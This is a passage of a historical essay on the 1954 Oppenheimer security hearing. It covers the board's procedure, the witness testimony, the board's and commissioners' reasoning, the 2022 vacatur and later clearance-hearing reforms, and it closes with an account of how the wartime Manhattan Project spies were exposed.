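Gordon Gray, president of the University of North Carolina and a former Secretary of the Army, chaired the board. The other members were Thomas Morgan, a former president of the Sperry Corporation, and Ward Evans, a chemistry professor at Northwestern University. According to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Strauss picked all three himself, largely because he expected them to vote against Oppenheimer. Evans, however, dissented from the board's decision.

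Strauss recruited Roger Robb, a combative trial lawyer from outside the agency, to present the case. The regulations allowed this, provided that Robb gave the board no opinion on the merits. The board first met on 5 April, a week before the hearing, and spent that week studying the files with Robb. Oppenheimer's lawyers were not allowed to attend. The rules allowed the board to read FBI reports that the defence could not see, but Robb's presence meant that the lawyer for one side could influence which items the members noticed and how they understood them. The members later reported that they had read about as much file material as testimony, which ran to more than 3,000 pages.

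Lloyd Garrison, Oppenheimer's lead lawyer, had no security clearance, partly because on 3 February he declined the AEC's offer to let him apply. He changed his mind on 26 March, but Nichols later said that by then the AEC had no time to complete a background investigation before the hearing ended. Yet Robb had received his clearance in eight days, and Garrison's request came seventeen days before the hearing began. The AEC could probably have cleared Garrison in time if Strauss had wanted it to. Even with clearance, he would have had no automatic right to see the FBI's reports, because the Bureau controlled access to them.

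Garrison had also asked for documents in advance, including the minutes of the 1947 decision to clear Oppenheimer. Nichols refused them all. At the hearing, Robb repeatedly produced papers the defence had not seen, some of which the AEC declassified on the spot so he could use them in cross-examination. Nichols defended this by pointing out that the AEC had offered to supply relevant documents where it could, while keeping the right to decide which were relevant and safe to release. He added that Oppenheimer himself could read any classified document that came up.

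Garrison replied that if the AEC could declassify a paper during cross-examination, it could have done so earlier without harming national security. Witnesses had been questioned about old events without a chance to refresh their memories, and he warned that "limitations of memory may have been mistaken for disingenuousness". Nichols had no good answer to Garrison's objection as it applied to the papers that Robb read aloud.

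The most damaging surprise was a secret recording Pash had made of his August 1943 interview with Oppenheimer. Robb questioned Oppenheimer closely about what he had told Pash before mentioning that the government had a record of his voice. The Army's written transcript was unreliable. According to the day-by-day list in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the lawyers discussed the correct wording on 19 April, five days after that cross-examination began. The table of corrections they eventually agreed on fills about ten printed pages. The errors probably did not decide the main point, since Oppenheimer had already conceded that the story he told Pash was false, but he had to answer for the details of an eleven-year-old conversation without having seen any transcript of it.

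Garrison told the AEC in advance which witnesses he planned to call. Robb refused to do the same, arguing that scientists testifying against Oppenheimer might come under pressure from their colleagues. His worry was reasonable, given how many eminent physicists supported Oppenheimer, but his refusal meant that Garrison's team had to cross-examine Teller and others with little preparation. Meanwhile, Strauss and Nichols were pressing people to testify for their side and suggesting points for them to make.

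The FBI was also listening to Oppenheimer's discussions with his lawyers, as historians have documented from the Bureau's files and Strauss's letters. *Brotherhood of the Bomb* cites FBI summaries and memoranda from January to April 1954 and mentions calls the Bureau monitored. The historian Priscilla McMillan, in a passage quoted in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, found that the FBI's liaison officer carried at least 273 wiretap reports to Strauss or Robb in the first half of 1954. The officer also brought Robb questions that Strauss wanted put to witnesses.

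Richard Pfau, Strauss's biographer, quotes a letter in which Strauss thanked the Bureau for its surveillance of Oppenheimer at Princeton. Strauss wrote that it had been "most helpful" because the AEC had known beforehand what moves Oppenheimer was considering. The letter is the strongest piece of evidence because it comes from the man who benefited, but it refers only to Princeton. Linder adds that agents bugged Garrison's office and that Strauss knew the surveillance was illegal. Most of the other commissioners, who would have to decide the case, knew little or nothing about these arrangements.

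### The testimony

The hearing opened on 12 April in a temporary government building in Washington and lasted until 6 May. Forty witnesses testified, 32 for Oppenheimer and eight for the AEC. Oppenheimer's witnesses included the physicists Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, the mathematician John von Neumann, the diplomat George Kennan, and two former chairmen of the AEC. Five of the AEC's witnesses were scientists, and the others were Pash, Borden and an Air Force general. Garrison chose not to cross-examine Borden, whose accusation had started the case.

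Oppenheimer began testifying on the first day, and Robb cross-examined him from 14 to 16 April. Robb soon turned to Chevalier. Oppenheimer admitted that he had invented the story he told Pash, and when Robb asked why, he answered, "Because I was an idiot." Robb then asked whether he had told Pash not one lie but "a whole fabrication and tissue of lies". Oppenheimer replied, "Right." People have often quoted Robb's phrase as Oppenheimer's own description.

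Robb also established that the friendship had continued. Oppenheimer had visited Chevalier in Paris in December 1953, at about the time Eisenhower was suspending his clearance, and he could offer only a "strong guess" that Chevalier was no longer active in the Communist Party. A security officer could reasonably dislike this, since Chevalier had once brought Oppenheimer a request for secrets. But the two had spent part of the visit with André Malraux, a fervent anti-Communist, and nobody showed that Oppenheimer had disclosed anything.

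Oppenheimer's committee had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds, but he testified that a new design in 1951 had changed his attitude because it was "technically sweet". He explained that scientists tended to go ahead with something like that and argue about what to do with it after it had worked. This testimony helped him against the claim that he had obstructed the project to the end, but it also made his moral objections look less firm and gave Robb an opening to question their sincerity.

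Groves testified on 15 April as a defence witness. He stood by his wartime decision to clear Oppenheimer and said that it would amaze him if Oppenheimer had ever knowingly committed a disloyal act. He had made such decisions personally because security officers could not understand the significance of much of the project's work. When Robb asked whether he would clear Oppenheimer today, Groves first gave his interpretation of the Atomic Energy Act's clause on access to Restricted Data. As he read it, the AEC had to refuse clearance if there was "any possibility other than a tortured one" that a man's associations, loyalty or character might endanger security, whether the chance was 5 or 10 per cent and however useful the man was. On that reading, Groves said, "I would not clear Dr. Oppenheimer today".

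This was probably the most damaging answer from any of Oppenheimer's witnesses, but it depended heavily on Groves's reading of the law. The AEC's criteria required officials to weigh the loss of a person's services, which Groves believed they had to ignore. He said he would stand by his interpretation even if others read the Act differently, and that he was concerned about Oppenheimer's past associations, not his present ones. Groves had therefore not changed his mind about Oppenheimer, but he thought Congress had taken away the discretion he had used in 1943.

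Lansdale, who testified the next day, knew the wartime file as well as anyone. He had interrogated Oppenheimer about the unnamed intermediary without learning the name, yet still believed that Oppenheimer was loyal. When Robb pressed him, Lansdale objected that people were treating associations from 1940 as if they meant the same thing in 1954, and called this a sign of hysteria. His testimony shows that an experienced security officer could know Oppenheimer had lied, resent it, and still conclude that he could be trusted with secrets.

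Isidor Rabi, a Columbia physicist who had served with Oppenheimer on the General Advisory Committee, questioned the need for a hearing. On 21 April he told the board that Oppenheimer was only a consultant, and "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period". Rabi then listed what the country had gained from Oppenheimer's work, beginning with the atomic bomb, and asked, "what more do you want, mermaids?" Two days later Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during the war, objected to the hydrogen bomb charge. He told the board that readers of Nichols's letter could take it to mean that Oppenheimer was on trial for holding strong opinions.

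Teller appeared for the AEC on 28 April. He told Robb that he had always assumed Oppenheimer was loyal, but that he had often found Oppenheimer's actions confused and hard to understand, and "would feel personally more secure if public matters would rest in other hands". Gray then asked whether clearing Oppenheimer would endanger the common defence and security, which was the question under the Act. Teller replied that he did not believe Oppenheimer would knowingly do anything to endanger it, but that if the question was Oppenheimer's wisdom and judgment since 1945, he thought it would be wiser not to grant clearance.

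Teller offered no evidence that Oppenheimer had leaked a secret or was likely to. He objected to Oppenheimer's influence on weapons policy, which the government could have ended by no longer consulting him, as Rabi had suggested. Garrison's team barely challenged Teller on this point. Samuel Silverman's cross-examination fills about a page of the printed transcript, compared with some fourteen pages for Robb's questioning.

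### A confidential hearing in print

Gray had promised on the first day that the proceedings would be confidential and that the AEC would not take the initiative in releasing anything about them. He repeated this to witnesses more than thirty times. The defence went to the press first. Garrison had heard that McCarthy was about to accuse an atomic scientist of espionage, and during the midday break on 12 April he allowed the *New York Times* to publish Nichols's letter and Oppenheimer's reply. Gray was angry for the rest of the hearing. He may not have known that Strauss had his own arrangement with the *Times* reporter and had promised to tell him if another newspaper was about to break the story.

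In June the AEC published almost all of the transcript. Strauss later claimed that it had no choice, because Commissioner Eugene Zuckert had lost part of the transcript on a train on 11 June. Green, who had drafted the charges, disputed this in a 1977 article, pointing out that the commissioners had discussed publication on 7 June, four days before the loss, and had authorised it on 14 June, a day after the missing pages were returned. According to Green, a listening device had picked up Oppenheimer's lawyers worrying that publication would ruin his image, and Strauss wanted to use the transcript to win over commissioners who might vote for Oppenheimer. Green was not neutral, as he had asked to leave the case in February and later resigned from the AEC. His dates undermine Strauss's explanation but do not establish Strauss's motive.

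The AEC published the 992-page transcript on 15 June without asking the witnesses for permission. A list of "highlights" directed readers to passages damaging to Oppenheimer. The AEC had removed classified passages, and the full text came out sixty years later in the 19 volumes of the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*. Two of the three board members had recommended against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance before the transcript came out, and on 29 June, one day before his contract expired, the commissioners agreed by four votes to one.

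## How the Oppenheimer decision was reasoned, and how it was later judged

Nine men judged Oppenheimer's case in 1954, and seven opposed restoring his clearance, for different reasons. Gordon Gray and Thomas Morgan, the majority on the Personnel Security Board, considered Oppenheimer loyal but held his conduct over the hydrogen bomb against him. The four commissioners who ruled against him said his opinions on the bomb had not influenced them, and one called him disloyal. Anyone who cites the case as a precedent has to say which of these judgments they mean.

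### Loyal, discreet and still a risk

The board reported on 27 May. All three members found Oppenheimer loyal, and the report credited him with "an unusual ability to keep to himself vital secrets". Gray and Morgan nevertheless advised against clearing him. They reasoned that the government had to resolve any doubt in favour of national security, and that the evidence left reasonable doubts about Oppenheimer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Special Oppenheimer Issue* (1954) printed the four findings behind those doubts:

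- his continuing conduct and associations showed a serious disregard for the security system
- he was susceptible to influence, in a way that could affect the country's security
- his conduct in the hydrogen bomb programme raised doubts about his taking part in future defence work
- he had been less than candid with the board in several instances

The board did not base its decision on Oppenheimer's old political ties. According to TIME's *A Matter of Character*, it excused them because he had accepted, when he took over the bomb project, that Communist activity was incompatible with government service, and because witnesses had convinced the board of his devotion to the country since then. TIME also printed the board's general principle that someone who was once a loyalty risk could be rehabilitated.

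A loyal, discreet person can in principle still endanger secrets. Suppose he decides for himself that a friend is harmless, and hides from investigators that the friend once brought him a request from a foreign government. He has betrayed nothing, but whoever sent the friend can try someone else. Gray and Morgan's first finding rested partly on this kind of behaviour. They accused Oppenheimer of "an arrogance of his own judgment" about other people's loyalty. His lawyers agreed in their brief that this described the Chevalier incident, but disputed the board's other examples.

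The evidence for the second finding was weaker. In 1943 Oppenheimer had protested when the Army drafted Rossi Lomanitz, a young physicist at Berkeley, and the board attributed his protest to pressure from Edward Condon. His lawyers replied that he was worried about the shortage of scientists, and that Ernest Lawrence had objected even more vehemently. In 1949 Oppenheimer testified to Congress about the politics of another physicist, Bernard Peters, then wrote to a newspaper after colleagues complained that Peters might lose his job. Neither episode involved a request for secrets, and the board had just found Oppenheimer unusually discreet. It therefore needed to explain why friends who could change his mind about a colleague's job might also get atomic secrets out of him.

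The hydrogen bomb finding depended on a different meaning of security, the strength of the arsenal rather than the safety of secrets. The board accepted that after Truman's decision Oppenheimer "did not oppose the project in a positive or open manner" and did not refuse to cooperate. But Gray and Morgan believed that the work would have gone faster with his enthusiastic support, and concluded that he had affected the country's security interests whatever his motives. By that reasoning, any adviser who argued against a weapon could become a security risk once the government decided to build it.

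Gray and Morgan did not much like their recommendation. They wrote that, without the "rigid circumscription of regulations", they could have suggested that the AEC stop consulting Oppenheimer. TIME reported that the AEC had told them that, if it did, he would still receive classified documents and other departments would still accept his clearance. Yet the AEC's criteria called for a common-sense judgment on the whole case, so the regulations gave the board more discretion than Gray and Morgan thought.

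Ward Evans, the board's third member, found Oppenheimer "still naive but extremely honest". In the dissent that TIME quoted, he argued that nobody on the board doubted Oppenheimer's loyalty, that the AEC had cleared him in 1947, and that he had become less of a risk since then. He also saw nothing in the testimony to show that Oppenheimer had hindered the hydrogen bomb. His comparison with 1947 is persuasive only if the earlier clearance was right and the government had not since raised its standard. TIME noted that the board's two Democrats opposed Oppenheimer while Evans, the Republican, supported him, so party loyalty does not explain the split.

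### The commissioners' reasons

Oppenheimer gave up his right to a hearing before the Personnel Security Review Board and asked the commissioners to decide immediately. They refused to hear oral argument, but on 7 June they accepted a written brief in which his lawyers answered the hearing board's four findings. Nichols sent the commissioners his own recommendation five days later.

Nichols agreed with the board's majority and added an argument about Oppenheimer's usefulness, which Campbell (1954) quoted at length in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*. Nichols wrote that Oppenheimer had been essential during the war, but that other scientists had since grown more competent and Oppenheimer had lost objectivity, probably by turning to politics. The AEC had consulted him on only six days in the two years since he left the General Advisory Committee. The criteria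 told officials to weigh a person's usefulness against the risk, but if the AEC rarely consulted him, it had little reason to hold a four-week hearing over his access.

Eugene Zuckert voted with Nichols, but his statement undermined Nichols's claim that the government could easily do without Oppenheimer. Zuckert (1954) explained that Los Alamos still sent Oppenheimer its most intimate weapons reports because people there valued his judgment. He added that the chairman of a government science advisory committee had recently written that Oppenheimer's counsel would be "of critical importance" to a coming study. Zuckert mentioned this to answer people who wanted the AEC to avoid a ruling by letting Oppenheimer's contract lapse. He argued, reasonably, that other agencies relied on the AEC's clearance and would soon raise the question again.

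Strauss, Zuckert and Joseph Campbell signed the majority opinion, which the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) published on 29 June. They argued that the Atomic Energy Act named character and associations as well as loyalty, so serious faults in either could disqualify a loyal man. They held that someone with Oppenheimer's access had to meet exemplary standards and that he fell far short. They gave six examples of defects in his character. Henry Smyth, a physicist and the only commissioner who voted for Oppenheimer, answered all six in his dissent.

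| The majority's example | Smyth's reply |
|---|---|
| In 1943 Oppenheimer lied to Boris Pash about the Chevalier incident. | This was inexcusable, but it happened eleven years ago and he had done nothing similar since. |
| He testified that he would not have supported Lomanitz's return to the project in 1943 had he known that Lomanitz was an active Communist or had disclosed information. He had told officers both things that year. | His memory failed him. He had sent the letter to John Lansdale, who already knew both facts, and had said he could not fully endorse the request. |
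| In 1943 he implied to Lansdale that he did not know Rudy Lambert, a Communist official he had met at least six times. | The charge depends on a garbled transcript. |
| In 1949 he wrote a letter to a newspaper that in effect contradicted his testimony about Peters. | He sent the committee a copy. He was arguing that political views should not cost a scientist a teaching job. |
| He called his committee's 1949 advice on the hydrogen bomb "surprisingly unanimous", although Glenn Seaborg, who was absent, had written to him that he could not conclude the country should hold back. | Seaborg's letter was tentative and he raised no objection at the next meeting. Oppenheimer left the letter in files he handed to the AEC. |
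| In 1950 he told the FBI he had not known that Joseph Weinberg was a Communist until it became public. In 1943 he had told Lansdale that Weinberg was a party member. | This charge also depends on the garbled transcript. |

Smyth (1954) was convincing about Peters and Seaborg, because a man trying to deceive the government would hardly have given it the evidence. He was less convincing about Lambert and Weinberg, because he did not say which words the transcriber had got wrong. The majority claimed there were more examples, but Smyth looked for other cases of obstruction and found only one, from 1950, when Oppenheimer declined to answer FBI questions about Jean Tatlock and another friend because they were dead and could not defend themselves.

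The majority's best argument concerned Chevalier. Oppenheimer had told Pash one story and the board another, so he had either lied to a federal officer in 1943 or committed perjury in 1954. The commissioners did not decide which, and this left unclear how much they had learned at the hearing. Perjury would have been a new and serious offence, but the government had known since at least 1946 that Oppenheimer admitted lying to Pash.

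The majority wrote that Oppenheimer's early Communist connections were not in themselves a controlling reason. It objected that he had continued to see such people, and especially to his meeting with Chevalier in Paris in December 1953. Smyth reviewed the post-war contacts and found little to object to. Oppenheimer saw his brother Frank about once a year, and had run into Lomanitz and another former associate, David Bohm, on a Princeton street on his way back from the barber. The majority also held that he had lent his name to Chevalier's dealings with the American embassy in Paris. According to Smyth, Oppenheimer had only suggested that Chevalier ask the embassy for advice, and an affidavit from its scientific attaché confirmed that Oppenheimer had not endorsed him.

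These disputes reflected a disagreement about what the security system was for. Smyth defined a security risk as someone who might reveal secrets, intentionally or not, and thought character and associations mattered only if they made that more likely. Investigators had watched Oppenheimer for most of eleven years without finding that he had disclosed any secrets, so Smyth voted to clear him. The Act's test of danger to the common defence or security supported this reading. But protecting secrets also depends on people reporting attempts to obtain them. Smyth accepted that officials could expect such cooperation, and treated Oppenheimer's failure to cooperate in 1943 as one regretted mistake.

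Zuckert argued that no single item of evidence would have decided the matter for him, but that together the items put the risk beyond acceptable bounds. Several weak signs can add up to a strong case if each adds new information, but many of the signs against Oppenheimer came from the same source, his circle of friends and students at Berkeley before and during the war. Counting each later contradiction about those people as a separate sign made the case look stronger than it was.

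Campbell thought his job was to review the case much as an appeal court would. He wrote that Oppenheimer had received every opportunity to defend himself, that the board members were honourable, and that the commissioners should uphold the board's decision unless they had compelling reasons not to. But he also said that Oppenheimer's opinions about the hydrogen bomb were irrelevant. This made it difficult for him to defer to the board, because one of its four findings concerned the bomb and it never said whether the other three would have been enough to deny clearance.

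Campbell also overlooked complaints about the procedure. He pointed out that the defence's final brief did not allege unfair treatment, but Lloyd Garrison had protested to Nichols on 1 June about the documents the AEC had withheld. Campbell also recorded two occasions when he thought the commissioners had departed from the AEC's procedures in this case. He probably did not know that, while the board was deliberating, Strauss and Roger Robb had asked J. Edgar Hoover to meet its members and encourage a finding against Oppenheimer. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* reports that Hoover declined.

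Thomas Murray agreed with the result but rejected the majority's reasoning. Murray (1954) defined loyalty as faithfulness to a lawful government, which anyone inside the security system showed by obeying security rules. Oppenheimer had associated with people the rules forbade and had not cooperated fully with investigators, so Murray judged him disloyal. The conclusion follows from the definition, but hardly anybody involved accepted that definition. Of the 38 witnesses other than Oppenheimer and his wife, only William Borden directly accused him of disloyalty, by the Federation of American Scientists' count. Zuckert wrote that the evidence did not justify the accusation. Murray's definition also erased the distinction between disloyalty and security risk, since it would make a clerk who carelessly broke a rule disloyal. The AEC's criteria left officials to weigh most associations, whereas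 Murray considered them a breach "however innocent in fact".

### Whether his advice counted against him

The board's majority openly counted Oppenheimer's position on the hydrogen bomb against him. The commissioners rejected that as a ground for their decision. Murray wrote most emphatically that the government may punish disobedience but not dissent, and cannot command a citizen's enthusiasm. Zuckert defended including the charge in Nichols's letter because the allegation that Oppenheimer's motives were improper was worth investigating, but he agreed with the board that the evidence did not support it.

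The majority opinion went further and asserted that the board had attached no importance to Oppenheimer's opinions in the 1949 debate either. This is hard to reconcile with the board's report, in which Gray and Morgan wrote that the project would have moved faster if he had supported it enthusiastically "either before or after" the decision, since the debate took place before the decision.

Officially, therefore, the final ruling did not rest on Oppenheimer's advice about the hydrogen bomb. That advice may still have influenced the outcome, since one of the majority's six examples concerned his committee's report on the bomb, and Nichols considered him less useful partly because of his political activity. Strauss, who had opposed him over the bomb, signed the majority opinion without writing a separate one. The critic Diana Trilling wrote in her 1954 essay *The Oppenheimer Case* that the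 transcript had changed her mind. She had suspected Oppenheimer because he was a former fellow traveller who had supported the most destructive possible weapon against Germany or Japan but opposed it against Russia. After reading the testimony, she decided that his old politics had nothing to do with his view of the bomb, and that officials had reopened his case because a dominant faction disliked his way of thinking. Strauss's preparations for the hearing support her account of why the case began, but Zuckert and Murray could still have voted for the reasons they gave.

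### The facts and the standard since 1947

The majority said that the hearing had uncovered significant information that the AEC had not known, and that no board had ever weighed the file with sworn testimony. Both claims were partly true. Seaborg's letter was new to the AEC, and the statement about Weinberg, the Peters letter and the Paris visit all came after the 1947 clearance.

The most serious item, however, was old. David Lilienthal, who had chaired the AEC in 1947, testified that the Chevalier episode was the only thing in the file that would have caused him the gravest concern. He had stopped worrying because General Groves and Lansdale had questioned Oppenheimer at the time and kept him on. This was weaker reassurance than Lilienthal supposed, because Groves had needed Oppenheimer to build the bomb, and keeping him on did not prove that Oppenheimer would have been an acceptable risk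 in peacetime.

Other officials had reached the same conclusion after 1947. Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, reviewed the file in 1950 and testified that it left him with no doubt of Oppenheimer's loyalty. Walter Whitman, who had chaired the Defense Department's Research and Development Board, recommended him for reappointment as a consultant in 1953. As far as Whitman could remember, the file he read contained everything in Nichols's letter except the item about the hydrogen bomb. He said he would make the same recommendation again.

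The formal standard for clearance had also changed since 1947, though less than the outcome had. Gray and Morgan phrased their recommendation in the "clearly consistent" terms of Eisenhower's 1953 order. Smyth applied both the new test and the Act's, and concluded that Oppenheimer passed both. The new wording allowed a refusal without requiring it. Two other changes after 1947 best explain the decision. The people now in charge were less willing to accept any doubt, and they had quarreled with Oppenheimer over weapons policy.

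### The case for refusing him

One can defend the decision without relying on the hydrogen bomb or Oppenheimer's Communist friends of the 1930s. He kept quiet about a Soviet approach for about eight months, lied about it, and then withheld Chevalier's name for almost four more months. He admitted under oath that his refusal had impeded an espionage investigation, and he stayed friends with Chevalier for another ten years. An unknown engineer with that record would probably have lost his clearance quickly. The New York *Herald Tribune*, as quoted in *Varied Press Reaction To Oppenheimer Case*, argued that Oppenheimer had to stand on an equal footing with men of far lesser genius.

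His defenders had good replies. Oppenheimer had reported the approach voluntarily and had given Pash the name of George Eltenton, the man in contact with the Soviet consulate. Trilling suggested that he named Eltenton because he thought him a spy and shielded Chevalier because he did not think him one. Smyth pointed out that Oppenheimer had told Groves in September 1943 that he would name Chevalier if ordered to, and that Groves did not order him to until December. From 1946 onwards, Oppenheimer had told the same story.

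The equal-footing argument also has a limit, because officials had far more evidence for predicting Oppenheimer's behaviour than they would have had for an ordinary engineer's. He had held the country's most important secrets for eleven years, much of that time under surveillance, and nobody had found a leak. His conduct in 1943 would have been a sound reason to refuse a new applicant, but by 1954 it was a poor guide to what he would do. Officials could also have kept him away from secrets without finding that his character was defective.

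### Historians and the full transcript

When the Department of Energy released the full transcript in October 2014, it put the passages that censors had removed in 1954 in a separate volume. East Carolina University's *New Evidence in the Case of J. Robert Oppenheimer* cites a *New York Times* report in which scholars said that the restored testimony contained nothing damning and tended to exonerate Oppenheimer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full* said more cautiously that, at first glance, the new passages might not change the established picture much. The two assessments are compatible, since most historians already thought Oppenheimer was innocent of spying. The release also kept the stenographers' mistakes, including a passage where Oppenheimer appears to say "you can't make an anomalous rise twice", although according to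 the writer Philip Stern he had said "omelet".

Historians still disagree about whether Oppenheimer ever joined the Communist Party. His biographers Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin maintain that he was only a fellow traveller, someone who supported many of the party's causes without joining. John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr, historians of American communism, argue that he was a member from 1939 to 1942 and left when he joined the bomb project. Almost all historians agree that he had no part in Soviet espionage.

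Whether Oppenheimer had been a Communist Party member affects how one judges the 1954 decision, although the board found no evidence that he was a member in the strict sense and no commissioner based his vote on membership. If Haynes and Klehr are right, Oppenheimer repeatedly lied to the government about his membership, which would support the majority's complaint about his truthfulness. It would not make him a spy, and his commitment to the party would still have ended twelve years before the decision. If Bird and Sherwin are right, the case against his character depends mostly on the Chevalier incident.

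Much of the later criticism concerns the hearing and its consequences rather than the charges. Priscilla McMillan called the hearing unjust and thought it had weakened respect for independent scientific thinking when the country badly needed it. Richard Polenberg, who edited an abridged transcript, saw the hearing as a reminder of how easily people can lose their rights. Linder considers Oppenheimer the most prominent victim of the McCarthy era.

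### The 2022 order

In 2004 a Senate committee unanimously passed a resolution that honoured Oppenheimer's loyal service but did not mention the hearing. The government formally disowned the decision only on 16 December 2022, when Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated it. In her order, as quoted in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, she found that the AEC had "failed to follow its own rules" and that these failures were material to the fairness of the proceeding. She thereby rejected the 1954 majority's claim that Oppenheimer had received a just hearing.

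Granholm vacated the decision without ruling on the merits of the case. Vacating a decision removes its legal force, but does not establish that the opposite decision would have been correct. She did not find that Oppenheimer had told the truth about Chevalier or that the commissioners should have cleared him. She also could not restore his clearance, because he had died in 1967. Calling the order an exoneration is fair as a description of what it found about the procedure, but overstates what it decided about the charges.

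### How hearings have changed

On 29 June 1959, five years to the day after the AEC published its decision, the Supreme Court decided *Greene v. McElroy*. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer and executive at a Navy contractor, had lost his clearance and then his job. Officials had relied on statements from people he could not identify or question. The Court ruled that neither Congress nor the President had explicitly authorised the Defense Department to take away a man's job in this way. It did not decide whether the Constitution forbade the procedure, so the President remained free to authorise it explicitly.

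Eisenhower responded in February 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which covered employees of government contractors. Departments now had to give an employee a written statement of reasons and time to prepare, let him bring a lawyer, and generally allow him to cross-examine people who had made disputed statements against him. The order made exceptions for confidential intelligence informants and for witnesses who were dead or seriously ill. It also let officials use some classified records that the employee could not see, and let a department head bypass the hearing procedure when national security required it.

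These changes would have helped Greene more than Oppenheimer, who had been able to question the witnesses at his hearing. His lawyers had suffered mainly from withheld documents, secret surveillance and the week Robb spent alone with the board, and a right to cross-examine did not solve any of those problems.

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court limited outside review of clearance decisions. Thomas Egan had lost his job as a labourer at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance, and he appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals. The Court held that the board could check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied it, whether Egan could have moved to a post that did not need one, and whether the Navy had followed the required steps. The board could not decide whether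 he deserved the clearance. The justices wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance and that officials should err, if they must, on the side of denial. An employee can therefore challenge a procedural failure before an outside body more easily than a poor judgment of his character.

Clearance hearings have become more like court proceedings. In one contractor's case, begun in July 2009, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals sent the applicant a statement of reasons, similar to a legal complaint, and recommended that an administrative judge decide the case. The statement listed the facts behind each concern, including foreign influence and the handling of protected information.

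The Department of Energy also uses administrative judges for contested Q clearances, whereas the AEC used boards that its managers picked. The judges belong to a separate Office of Hearings and Appeals, which should make it harder for an official like Strauss to choose who hears a case. The employee receives a written summary of the department's concerns and can have a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine, and either side can take the judge's decision to an appeal panel. But the department's rules still require officials to resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so in practice the employee has to remove the doubt.

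## What the espionage record shows about whether clearance stopped spies

At least four people at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union during the war, and officials had cleared all of them. Another man spied at Oak Ridge and at a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, while holding a top-secret clearance. Historians can now see what vetting caught by comparing what officials knew about each man when they let him in with how he was eventually exposed.

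### How the spies came to light

The most important discoveries came from Soviet cables. Soviet intelligence officers in the United States reported to Moscow in code, and from 1943 American and British codebreakers tried to read their messages in the Venona project. The cables dated from 1940 to 1948, and the American government kept the decrypted texts secret until 1995 (Klehr and Haynes, 2019, *Project SOLO and the Seborers*). Each spy had a cover name, so investigators had to find a person whose career matched the details in the cables. In August 1949 they worked out that a source called "Rest" was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project with a group of British scientists.

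A match of this kind was not enough to bring a case to court. Britain's National Archives notes that Fuchs's conviction in 1950 rested solely on his confession, and that the investigation had produced no evidence of his spying. His confession led the FBI to his courier, Harry Gold, who led it to David Greenglass.

| Spy | Born in | How he entered the project | Warning signs at the time | How officials found him |
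|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Germany | Britain cleared him for its own bomb project in 1941 | Pre-war allegations of communist activity | Decrypted cables, 1949 |
| Theodore Hall | New York | He joined Los Alamos as a young physicist in 1944 | Not known | Decrypted cables, 1949 |
| David Greenglass | New York | The Army assigned him as a machinist | Not known | Gold named him in 1950 |
| George Koval | Iowa | The Army assigned him to a technical unit | A communist youth and eight years in the Soviet Union, which the Army missed | FBI inquiry, mid-1950s |
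| Oscar Seborer | United States | The Army assigned him to a technical unit | Communist relatives, whom security agencies noticed only after the war | FBI informant, 1954–55 |

Background investigations exposed none of the five. The codebreakers did much better, but they overestimated their success. In August 1950 the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA), which worked on the cables, reported that the FBI had identified and arrested all the major figures in the atomic spy ring. At that time Hall was still free, Seborer was working for the Navy, and Koval had gone back to Moscow. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951 but never charged him.

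### What officials knew beforehand

British officials had several chances to stop Fuchs. He had fled Germany in 1933, and German police later told the British that he had campaigned for the Communist Party, but the British gave the report little weight because it came from the Gestapo. In 1941 the physicist Rudolf Peierls wanted Fuchs for secret atomic work. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes Peierls's recollection of explaining that Fuchs would be useless to him unless he knew what the work was for, and that there was "no half-way house". Officials cleared Fuchs. According to a Soviet file quoted on the same site, he had been a Soviet source since August 1941.

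After the war Fuchs took a post at Harwell, Britain's atomic research establishment, and the security service investigated him again. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, the inquiry reviewed his record, including the old allegations, and found nothing incriminating, though he was still spying. His name had also appeared in a notebook among the papers from the Canadian spy case, but Time's *Spies* reported that nobody made the connection for a long time.

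The Army found warning signs about Clarence Hiskey, a chemist from Milwaukee, but hired him anyway. His former professors told counterintelligence officers that he was "an out-and-out Red", according to *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (Klehr and Haynes, 2023). He worked on the bomb project at Columbia University and later in Chicago. In 1944, after another tip about his politics, investigators followed him and saw him meet a man they later identified as Arthur Adams, a Soviet military intelligence officer. By June of that year Adams had sent Moscow about 1,000 pages on film, although it is unclear how much came from Hiskey.

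The Army then called Hiskey up for active duty and posted him to a base near the Arctic Circle. An investigator who searched his luggage on the way found seven pages of secret notes on the project. Nobody prosecuted him, because a trial would have drawn attention to the bomb and much of the evidence came from break-ins and warrantless searches. His case is a good argument for having a personnel security system at all, because officials could take away his access on evidence they could not have used in court.

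George Koval's past was unusually easy to check. He grew up in Sioux City, Iowa, where neighbours later told the FBI that he had spoken openly of his communist beliefs. In 1932 he moved with his family to the Soviet Union, where he earned a degree in Moscow and became a Soviet citizen. Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, trained him as an agent and sent him back to the United States in 1940. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*, he used his real name but told colleagues that he was an orphan from New York. The Army drafted him in 1943 and sent him to Oak Ridge the next year to monitor radiation, a job that gave him free access to the site.

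A few interviews in Sioux City would probably have exposed Koval, so his case shows only that wartime checks were shallow. Smithsonian Magazine suggests several reasons why nobody conducted those interviews: counterintelligence officers were concentrating on Germany, Groves preferred the Army's investigators to the FBI, and the project put talent ahead of a clean record, as it did with Oppenheimer.

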